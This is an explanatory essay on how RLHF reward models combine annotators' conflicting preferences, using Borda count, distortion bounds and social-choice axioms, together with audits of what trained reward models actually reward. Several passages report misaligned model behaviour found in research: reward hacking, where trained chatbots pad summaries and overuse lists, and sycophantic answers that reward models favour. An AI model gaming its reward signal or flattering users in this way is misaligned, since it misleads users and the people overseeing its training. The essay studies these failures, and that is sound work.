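A training record doesn't show how the annotator weighed the criteria, or who the annotator was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains an AI system to advise students on applying to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most come from well-off families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The system therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money.

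### Borda count

Hidden context also includes annotators' random mistakes and whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Training has to combine all of this into one score per output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank outputs by a voting rule called Borda count. An output's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to each of the other outputs.

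The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition on pairs, so the result also holds if a developer draws both outputs independently from the same source, although common outputs then count for more in the average.

When the Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons as closely as it can, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising an output's score raises its predicted share of wins against the same opponents, so an output that wins more often on average must have a higher score. This holds even if the model is false and the annotators agree on nothing.

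### Three answers and two groups

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is the Condorcet winner, because a majority of annotators prefer it to each of the other answers. But B has the highest Borda count, so the reward model scores it highest, 0.31 above A, and scores C 1.24 below A. The model predicts that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, but only 40% do.

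Reinforcement learning can turn this small gap into a large one. If a language model starts by giving each of the three answers equally often, and the penalty for drifting from that starting behavior has a weight β of 0.1, the model ends up giving B about 95% of the time.

If annotators never compare B with C, A scores 0.41 above both, and B and C tie even though everyone prefers B to C. A and B tie if annotators compare B with C a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs. If a language model generates the two outputs in each comparison independently, A ranks first only when C makes up less than a fifth of its outputs. The order of A and B therefore depends on how often annotators see C, although everyone thinks C is worse than B.

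Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely claimed to rank C above B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive to misreport makes RLHF vulnerable.

### Which answer people prefer

The case for A is that most annotators would choose it over either alternative. If A and B were the only answers, A would win, and it seems odd that adding an answer everyone thinks is worse than B should put B ahead of A.

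The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those preferred by a narrow majority. They also report the standard criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Strength of preference could decide between A and B, but the choices don't measure it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B then has an average of 0.94 and A has 0.60. But if the larger group values B at 0.1 and the smaller group values A at 0.9, the averages are 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B. In both cases, the larger group ranks A above B and the smaller group ranks B above A.

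A majority prefers A in each direct comparison, but people prefer B most often against the available alternatives, so neither answer is simply "what people prefer". This complicates the view that comparisons measure existing preferences. Every annotator in the example has a complete and stable ranking, yet the group's ranking depends on the method used to combine the individual rankings.

Defenders of that view can reply that the group also has a target, the average of its members' utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training ranks outputs by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output. Someone who checks medical dosages and occasionally makes a mistake might come close to meeting this condition. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone.

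Borda count replaces each person's utility for an output with the output's percentile in that person's ranking, so an answer that saves one person's education and one that is merely another person's favourite can both get the top percentile. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues used options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was equally likely to be twice the number or zero, depending on the hidden context, so average utility still rose with the number. But option 0.79 beat about 89% of the others on average, and option 0.9 beat only about 50%. The learned scores closely followed Borda count rather than average utility.

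### When strength of preference is unseen

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much average utility can be lost. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained system. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the utility that was possible.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

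P(a person chooses A over B) = σ(k × (u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is that person's utility, and k is how strongly differences in utility affect their choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

when there are many possible outputs, however many people take part. This is about 2.5 when k is 5.

The college example shows why. Suppose 20% of students value an answer about the grant at 1 and an alternative at 0, while the rest value the grant answer at 0 and the alternative at 0.1. With k equal to 5, the first group almost always chooses the grant answer. The others prefer the alternative so slightly that they still choose the grant answer 38% of the time. Overall, each answer gets almost exactly half the choices, but the grant answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the alternative only 0.08. If there were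 many alternatives like this one, a developer who saw only even splits could not pick out the grant answer.

Noise helps here, as it did for Thurstone. Without it, everyone would always choose the answer they liked better, and the grant answer would lose by 80% to 20%. But noise reveals strength of preference only up to a point, because someone who already chooses an answer 99% of the time can't choose it much more often, even if they come to value it more.

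Borda count's distortion can exceed the unavoidable minimum. When k is 5, Gölz and colleagues guarantee only that it is at most about 6.4, and for large k it can be roughly twice the minimum or more. They point out that the same problem applies to public leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. The top-ranked chatbot may be less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it.

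The penalty for drifting from the original language model can make the results worse. Suppose 97% of people value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Annotators nearly always compare X or Y with Z. With k equal to 5, X beats Z about 3.2% of the time and Y beats Z about 3.6% of the time, so the reward model scores Y higher than X. Yet X would beat Y 71% of the time in a direct comparison, and X's average utility is more than six times as high. This ranking does no harm if the system can give Z, but if the original model almost never writes Z, the penalty can keep Z rare, and training then favours Y over X. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k.

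These are worst-case results, so they don't show how far real systems fall short. They also rely on treating one person's utility of 1 as equal to another's, which a critic of average utility may reject.

### When everyone agrees

Under any rule, an answer that everyone prefers to another should presumably rank above it. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, calls this requirement Pareto optimality. Borda count satisfies it when everyone has a consistent ranking. If everyone prefers B to C, then in each person's ranking B beats C and every answer that C beats, so B gets a higher count.

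*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee can fail when the reward model can't produce every combination of scores for the outputs. The paper studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature of an output by a weight and add up the results. The last layer of a typical reward model works this way. For a broad class of loss functions that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, the paper constructs cases in which every annotator prefers one output to another but the reward model scores the other higher, even though all pairs appear equally often.

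Another axiom is pairwise majority consistency. If the majority preferences form a ranking that the reward model can represent, the model must produce that ranking. Linear reward models trained in the usual way can fail this axiom too. Borda count also fails it in the 60/40 example, where the majority ranking is A, B, C but its scores put B first.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure of Pareto optimality with a small example. Suppose a reader values wit ten times as much as rhyme and compares three poems:

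| Poem | Rhyme | Wit | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The reader prefers R to Q. Suppose also that the overall size of the reward model's weights is fixed, so more weight on rhyme means less on wit. P differs from Q and R mainly in rhyme, and by a large amount, so training reduces the loss most by putting nearly all the weight on rhyme. The model then ranks Q above R, although the only reader prefers R.

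Training usually doesn't fix the size of the weights, but disagreement between annotators limits it in a similar way. If some annotators choose P and others choose Q, a very wide gap between the two scores raises the loss on the choices that favor the lower-scored response. Because the weights are limited, training may give more weight to large differences that annotators dispute, at the expense of small ones that they all judge alike.

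Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that relies only on the majority preference for each pair can also violate Pareto optimality. They propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that a linear reward model can represent and that respect every unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top down, choosing for each place the eligible output that wins the most majority contests. The rule satisfies both axioms, but developers can't substitute it for the usual loss function because it is a procedure for choosing a ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that violates the axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model but doesn't rule out violations.

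### Near-copies

Both groups rank B and C next to each other, as they might if C were a clumsy paraphrase of B. When only A and B are compared, A leads by 0.41. Adding C puts B ahead of A by 0.31, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

Halpern and colleagues think such cases arise naturally in language models, which often express the same answer in many ways. Exact copies are fairly easy to remove, but the number of near-copies left depends partly on how a developer generated and filtered the outputs.

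*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a near-copy of an existing output should barely change the scores. The usual method doesn't meet this requirement, even with a penalty on large scores. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss meets it.

Weighting alone doesn't settle the case of A and the clumsy paraphrase. If a developer counts B and C as versions of one answer and gives that answer and A half the weight each, C still has a quarter of the total, which is more than a fifth, so B still comes first. The developer also has to decide which outputs count as the same answer. Two replies to the frightened son might differ by only a few words, but one could say "months" where the other says "years".

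*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* also notes that copies should perhaps have some influence on the scores, because adding outputs may improve the dataset if it was originally unrepresentative.

### One label for each pair

The preference probabilities so far have been based on many people's choices, but in practice usually at most one annotator judges a given pair, so the recorded probability is either 0 or 1. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this helps explain why RLHF works well despite violating so many axioms. It proves that with such data, the reward model can give the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one.

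If each pair is compared once, an output's Borda count is the share of its opponents that it beat, so an output that beat them all must rank first. But Xiao and colleagues define majorities by the recorded comparisons, so here the majority for each pair is one annotator's choice, which may differ from what most annotators prefer.

Imagine that a developer asks a different randomly chosen annotator about each pair in the 60/40 example. B always beats C, but the other two results are uncertain:

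| Recorded result | Probability |
|---|---|
| A beats both rivals | 36% |
| B beats both rivals | 40% |
| A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A | 24% |

B is therefore more likely than A to be the recorded winner, even though A is the Condorcet winner among annotators. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that one label per pair recovers what most annotators prefer.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest having several annotators judge each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. With 11 annotators per pair, A wins both of its contests about 57% of the time, and with 101, about 96% of the time. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects already reduce their labels to majority votes. Doing so removes the difference between a preference shared by 51% of annotators and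 a unanimous one.

### Other ways to combine the choices

Since training has to combine people's choices somehow, developers can't avoid choosing a rule by using the standard loss. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about preference learning in general, arguing that every training objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule. In the 60/40 example, different methods give different results:

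| Method | Result | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | B | Doing well against many alternatives matters more than winning each direct contest |
| Distribution of scores, judged by its low end | B | Avoiding answers that some people may strongly reject matters most |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble, sampled at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Each view deserves influence in proportion to its support |
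| Nash learning from human feedback | A | A majority should not prefer some other answer |
| Copeland rule, chosen explicitly | A | The number of majority wins matters, but their size doesn't |

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores. One version gives each output a bell curve with its own centre and width, as in the general form of Thurstone's law. The method can fit the 60/40 example almost perfectly by giving A a very wide curve, centred a little above the narrow curves of B and C. Ranking the outputs by the centres of their curves puts A first, but ranking by a low percentile puts B first. The method shows that people disagree about A, but a developer still has to decide how much that disagreement should lower A's ranking.

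Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method by training reward models on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, without labeling which was which. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one, using prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A standard reward model did so 25% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32% of the time when responses were judged by the average, and 13% when they were judged by the lowest percentile. In both cases it judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

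Caution is appropriate in this case, because a response that is very helpful to a bank robber shouldn't score well on average. But the same rule would penalise a joke that most people love and a few find tasteless.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of weighted reward functions, called an ensemble. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of functions that score one output above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Two functions are enough for the 60/40 example, one for each group.

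However, the ensemble may not match the real groups. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among three answers. Half might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which would make B everyone's second choice. But every pair would also split evenly if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, and then A would be everyone's second choice. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, however many are collected, so they can't show which answer is the compromise.

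Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can be approximately calibrated, and that developers can remove reward functions that represent extreme views with a limited loss of accuracy. A developer can use the ensemble to show a user several answers or blend them into one, to let users choose a viewpoint, or to pick a function at random according to its weight. Random selection represents views in proportion to their weight, which may be fair for poems, but it is a bad way to decide whether to recommend herbal tea for cancer, even if 5% of annotators favour it. Deciding which views are too extreme to include is therefore another value judgement, which developers can't make from the percentages alone.

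Munos and colleagues' Nash learning from human feedback does not score answers. Two imaginary players each choose a strategy, which is how often to give each answer, and each tries to give answers that annotators prefer to the other player's. The method looks for a strategy that no other strategy beats on average. In the 60/40 example, that strategy always gives A. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons, it gives each answer a third of the time.

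Gölz and colleagues show that this method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in their model, even with the penalty for drifting. But a good worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure that minorities are served well. In the 60/40 example, 40% of users would always get the answer they like least. If the majority only slightly preferred A and the minority strongly objected to it, B would have been much better on average.

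*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to choose how to combine people's feedback. For example, a developer might adopt the axiom that the combined result must respect any preference everyone shares, then pick a rule that guarantees this. Stating the rule openly lets people object to it, but the theory can't determine which axioms matter most or who has the right to decide.

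If the rule for combining people's comparisons determines what counts as a better response, then different rules define different targets, but if that standard exists independently of the rule, it can be used to choose between rules. For example, if the question is whether a dose is safe, a good rule is one that tends to identify safe doses.

### Several values in one person

The same conflicts can arise without disagreement between people. Suppose a single annotator judges by accuracy 60% of the time and by kindness 40% of the time. If the annotator ranks three replies A, B, C by accuracy and B, C, A by kindness, the annotator's records look exactly like those of the two groups, and the reward model again puts B first.

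An annotator who weighs accuracy against kindness before every choice may still have one consistent ranking, which a reward model can learn. The problem arises when the annotator switches between values, as Chang's holidaymaker did, or when a developer asks about each value separately and pools the answers.

Hollender and Kraiczy study pooled answers of this kind, treating each principle in a written list, such as being helpful or avoiding toxic language, as a voter that ranks responses. If Pareto optimality is violated, a response can score higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. They think this axiom matters more for principles than for people, because a handful of principles will rank two responses the same way more often than a large crowd will.

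Their result also holds for some reward models that are more flexible than linear ones. The best-fitting scores can reverse a unanimous ranking when the model is a formula that uses powers of the features up to any fixed limit, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limited weights. The proofs use outputs with carefully chosen positions, so they show that such reversals are possible but not how often they occur in large reward models.

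Better data can help in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model respects unanimous principles if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between outputs evenly and all the differences have the same size. A pair such as P and Q could then no longer outweigh a pair such as Q and R just because its outputs are further apart. Covering every direction evenly isn't enough if the sizes vary. A developer can rescale the differences to the same size, but real outputs are unlikely to cover every direction evenly.

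The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* claims more broadly that even coverage recovers the axiomatic guarantees, but in the full paper majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If accuracy has 51% of the weight and kindness 49%, most people would want a compromise, but majority consistency would require the scores to follow accuracy alone. A small change in the weights would make them follow kindness alone.

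A compromise is also easier to justify within one person than between people. There is no agreed unit for comparing how much two strangers care about an answer, but a single annotator can often say that B is much kinder than A and only slightly less accurate. The annotator could then rank the replies by weighing the sizes of those differences, which separate votes for accuracy and kindness leave out. If the two values have no common measure, however, even a single annotator may be unable to rank the replies.

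## What trained reward models respond to, and what they represent

Borda counts describe how scores would rank outputs if training had unlimited comparisons. A real reward model learns from a limited number, and it usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. To learn what its scores respond to, researchers can examine the choices it was trained on, test the trained model, or compare models trained on the same choices.

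### Patterns in the choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which response annotators chose, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They turned each response into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtracted one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes such numbers using a few features from a longer list, then reduced each difference to about four features out of 32. A language model described each feature in words. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of winning when length stayed the same:

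| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

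These features capture much of what a reward model can learn from the same data. They predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Some annotators also explained their choices. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

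The features correlate with the annotators' choices but may not have caused them. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so they probably weren't hostile to sustainability. Movva and colleagues found that the responses mentioned sustainability when it had little to do with the prompt. A reward model trained on these choices might still give a lower score to a response about sustainability when someone asks how to insulate a house.

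Comparisons can't reveal a preference about a feature that never differs within a pair. Contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with subjects such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, one language model wrote four responses with diverse values, so annotators could choose between those values. The way responses are generated therefore limits what a reward model can learn, whatever the annotators prefer.

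Arena visitors often voted for unsafe responses over refusals, and a reward model trained on their votes apparently learned the same preference. Movva and colleagues trained the model and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. It was right only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed up to 1,000 of the votes that most clearly favoured an unsafe response over a refusal, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects.

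### Length and flattery

Earlier audits usually began with a suspected flaw. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement in their experiments. The same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's opinion to a correct one. These results made length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) the standard examples of what reward models get wrong.

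Researchers now know of many more such features, and the same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. Movva and colleagues found that a critical tone, roughly the opposite of sycophancy, helped a response on Reddit but hurt it in Community Alignment. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A claim that reward models favour jokes or flattery is therefore incomplete without a named dataset. A developer who mixes datasets may also be training one network on conflicting preferences.

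Length is still useful for predicting choices, but it may matter mostly in combination with other features. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF, and all of them scored below 0.74 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. They then also gave each model the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt, and the best score rose to 0.84. Each feature had only a weak effect alone, which makes sense because annotators see a long refusal differently from a long answer.

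### Scoring every one-word answer

An audit of the human choices can't show how a reward model will score text unlike its training data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the best-performing public reward models with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every possible one-token answer, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. There were about 128,000 such answers for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

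Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different scores. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. One model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and abuse, and the other gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

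The reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. Part of the reason is that positive words are more common, but the effect remained in some models after Christian and colleagues allowed for this. It was clearest when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, where eight of the ten models showed it. Annotators have no obvious reason to prefer a word just because it is common, so the researchers suspect that the bias comes from the language models the reward models were built on.

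They also compared the scores with 1.8 million choices on EloEverything, a website where visitors rank things, people and concepts. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the visitors, and two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models placed it around 320th on average, and one reward model ranked "Sports bra" above more than 7,000 other items. Some disagreement with the visitors is unsurprising, because they are not a representative sample and they saw pictures and a differently worded question. These differences don't explain the disagreement among the ten reward models, which were all given the same question.

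More worryingly, the visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. In a search for longer answers, one reward model gave some of its lowest scores to text containing "Jews", whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which suggests that it penalizes any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues think such penalties may come from safety training, in which names of minority groups often appear in rejected responses. They could not check this because developers document their training data poorly.

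One-word answers are an artificial test because annotators normally compare whole responses, and Movva and colleagues doubt that the findings carry over to ordinary prompts. The test does show that reward models with similar results on a public benchmark can assign very different scores on inputs the benchmark doesn't cover.

### What a reward model inherits

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" might have come from differences in training. To find its source, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 27 positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked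 about the worst thing.

The language models already differed in the same way. DPO treats the change in an output's probability as its score, and Christian and colleagues used this idea to work out what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. In all 21 pairs they tried, that reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

They then trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In further runs, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

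More data largely overcame the inherited values in these runs, so the results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that preference training can't readily do so. But the researchers tested only one contrast between values, and a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A gap also remained in another developer's reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved its biases too.

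### Equal accuracy, different scores

Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, so a cleaner test would compare models that differ only in the random choices made during training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a language model from scratch, each with a different random seed. The seed determined random choices such as the network's starting weights and the sample of text it learned from. They then trained five reward models from each copy, using five more seeds and the same preference data. They repeated this for several tasks and three network sizes.

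Twenty-five reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to their training data. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on conversations, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. Disagreement also grew as a language model was trained on one reward model's scores, because the language model's outputs became less like the preference data.

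*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) comes close to a replication, with ten reward models trained on the same comparisons from the same starting network. The variance in a given response's score across the models averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. When two responses' scores differ by 2, a reward model predicts that 88% of annotators would choose the higher-scoring one. Differences in the models' arbitrary zero points could explain part of the variance, but the paper rules them out as the only cause.

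*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found a smaller effect on benchmark results. Across five seeds, a reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011, but its score in a category that depends on subtle differences varied by 0.072. Neither project changed the pretraining seed, so their results support the finding that chance matters during preference training but don't retest the larger effect of pretraining.

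Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests on summaries, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

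Averaging the outputs of several reward networks can't remove errors that every network makes. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the conversation data contained lists, so annotators showed no visible preference for them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the chatbot's responses contained lists, even when the reward was an average of five networks. For summaries, annotators had preferred slightly longer texts that copied slightly more from the original. Reinforcement learning doubled the summaries' length and their longest stretch of copied text.

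These results help explain how a reward model can work even though many score functions fit the same comparisons. Preference training starts from a network that already treats some texts as similar, and it usually ends at a function that is easy to reach from there. Some of the features it inherits are useful. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences by adding a small scoring layer to existing features of a Gemma chat model, including one that responds to false statements. A few thousand comparisons could hardly teach a network to distinguish true statements from false ones, but they can teach a network that already does so to use the distinction in its scores.

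The original language model supplies something like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, because it was trained on ordinary text, which contains a lot of information about what people want. But nobody chose these assumptions for this purpose, and a model trained with a different random seed or by a different company would have supplied different ones.

### What a score could be about

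These audits show what raises or lowers a score, but not what the score represents. Suppose that in every training comparison, the longer response was also the more helpful one and the one the annotator chose. The trained network would score long responses highly, but it could be tracking helpfulness, the annotators' approval or length, because all three fit the training data equally well.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in bacteria. Fred Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" describes marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them north and downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface that would kill them. The pull could represent the direction of magnetic north or the direction of safe water, which are the same in the bacteria's normal surroundings. Someone holding a bar magnet can make the two directions differ and draw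 the bacteria into water that kills them.

If a state represents whatever it reliably indicates, the pull represents the local magnetic field, since it follows the field even when a bar magnet is nearby. Dretske's earlier work developed an account of this kind. Within the training data, the reward model's score indicates helpfulness, approval and length equally well, so the account gives it no single content. The account may give it one once the network scores new responses, but which one depends on which responses count. Reinforcement learning keeps changing those responses, so a high score may come to indicate a list simply because the chatbot has started producing so many lists.

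This account also makes it hard to explain how a score could be wrong. If a score represents whatever it reliably correlates with, then the scores of a network that always favours padded responses accurately represent length rather than misrepresenting helpfulness.

Ruth Millikan's "Biosemantics" (1989) looks instead at why a representation has survived. The bacteria's ancestors lived because the pull led them away from oxygen, so on her account the pull represents safe water, and the bar magnet makes it misrepresent. Applied to the reward model, this kind of account favours either approval or helpfulness over length, which merely correlated with both. The case for approval is that training kept the weights that predicted annotators' clicks, and would have produced different weights if annotators had clicked on the shorter responses. The case for helpfulness is that the developers then kept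 the network because it helped them produce a more helpful chatbot.

On this account, scores can be wrong, but what they represent depends on which kind of selection matters and on why the developers kept the network. A developer who wanted only to win votes on Arena would have kept the same network because it predicted approval, and the same scores would then represent something different.

Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that what a system's states represent depends on what explains its success at its tasks. If the task is to make a chatbot more helpful, the correlation between scores and helpfulness explains that success directly, while the correlation with length explains it only because longer responses are more helpful. So the score of a network that did little more than count words could still represent helpfulness, although something inside the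 network would represent length. If developers used the same network only to predict votes, the score's correlation with approval would explain its success most directly.

Helpfulness is a weaker explanation once the network fails. When summaries double in length without getting better, there is no success for helpfulness to explain. The chatbot writes longer summaries because they received higher scores. Someone who defines what the score represents by what explains the network's successes will still say that it misrepresents helpfulness, but someone who wants the best explanation of everything the system does has a reason to say that it represents length.

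"Approval" may cover several things. Patrick Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) points out that people value things in different ways, through desires, preferences and, if they learn by reinforcement, reward functions of their own. An annotator may enjoy a flattering answer and still want the chatbot to be frank. If annotators usually click on what they enjoy, their comparisons won't show whether the score represents what they enjoy or what they want. Butlin sees some reason to think that AI systems aligned with people's reward functions would help them live well, but considers this very uncertain.

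### Separating the candidates

A developer can find out what the score responds to by writing pairs of answers in which the three candidates differ:

| Pair of answers | Helpfulness favours | Approval favours | Length favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer, and the same answer with repetition that annotators dislike | the short one | the short one | the padded one |
| A correct answer, and an equally long one with a confident mistake that annotators miss and like | the correct one | the mistaken one | neither |
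| A short correct answer, and a long one with such a mistake | the short one | the long one | the long one |

A developer who used only pairs like the one in the last row couldn't separate approval from length, and would learn little about either. The other two pairs together separate all three candidates. Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025, editing responses to exaggerate features such as length, jargon and flattery. They found that reward models often favoured the exaggerated versions when people didn't.

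*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes how AlphaZero, a chess program, learned to value its queen because having one usually helps it win. It will still sacrifice the queen when that leads to a win. Similarly, a reward model that used length only as a sign of helpfulness would stop rewarding length when a response was obviously padded. The doubled summaries suggest that Eisenstein and colleagues' networks did not do this reliably.

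Arena provided a naturally occurring version of the second test, with safety in place of accuracy. Visitors approved of responses that count as wrong on a safety benchmark, and the reward model's scores usually agreed with the visitors' judgments. This is good evidence that the scores followed approval more closely than safety, at least on those questions.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model's internal activity into features and uses GPT-4o to describe the texts that activate each one. One feature responds to discussions of privacy, respect and responsible communication. It might track ethical reasoning or only the vocabulary people use to discuss ethics. A researcher could test this by writing cruel advice in respectful language and checking whether the feature still responds. Switching the feature off would then show whether it affects the score.

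No such experiment would settle the philosophical disagreement, because people can agree about how the network will score the next response and still disagree about what the score represents. Suppose every test showed that the score responded only to length. Someone who thinks a state represents what it indicates would conclude that the score is about length. Someone who looks at why developers kept the network could say that the score is about helpfulness and is usually wrong.

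### Predictions and instructions

Petersen argues that a machine's state usually isn't enough to determine the content of its values. He also distinguishes indicative content, which concerns how things are, from imperative content, which concerns what to do. Some representations have both. For example, an animal's goal of gathering purple berries directs what it does next and also reflects a guess that the berries are good to eat.

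A reward score has a similar double role. While the reward model is being trained, its score works like a prediction, because training adjusts the network when the scores don't match annotators' choices. When reinforcement learning begins, developers usually stop changing the reward model, and its score then works more like an instruction. Training now adjusts the language model to raise its scores, and no longer corrects the scores to match annotators' choices unless developers collect new comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did while training Hopper.

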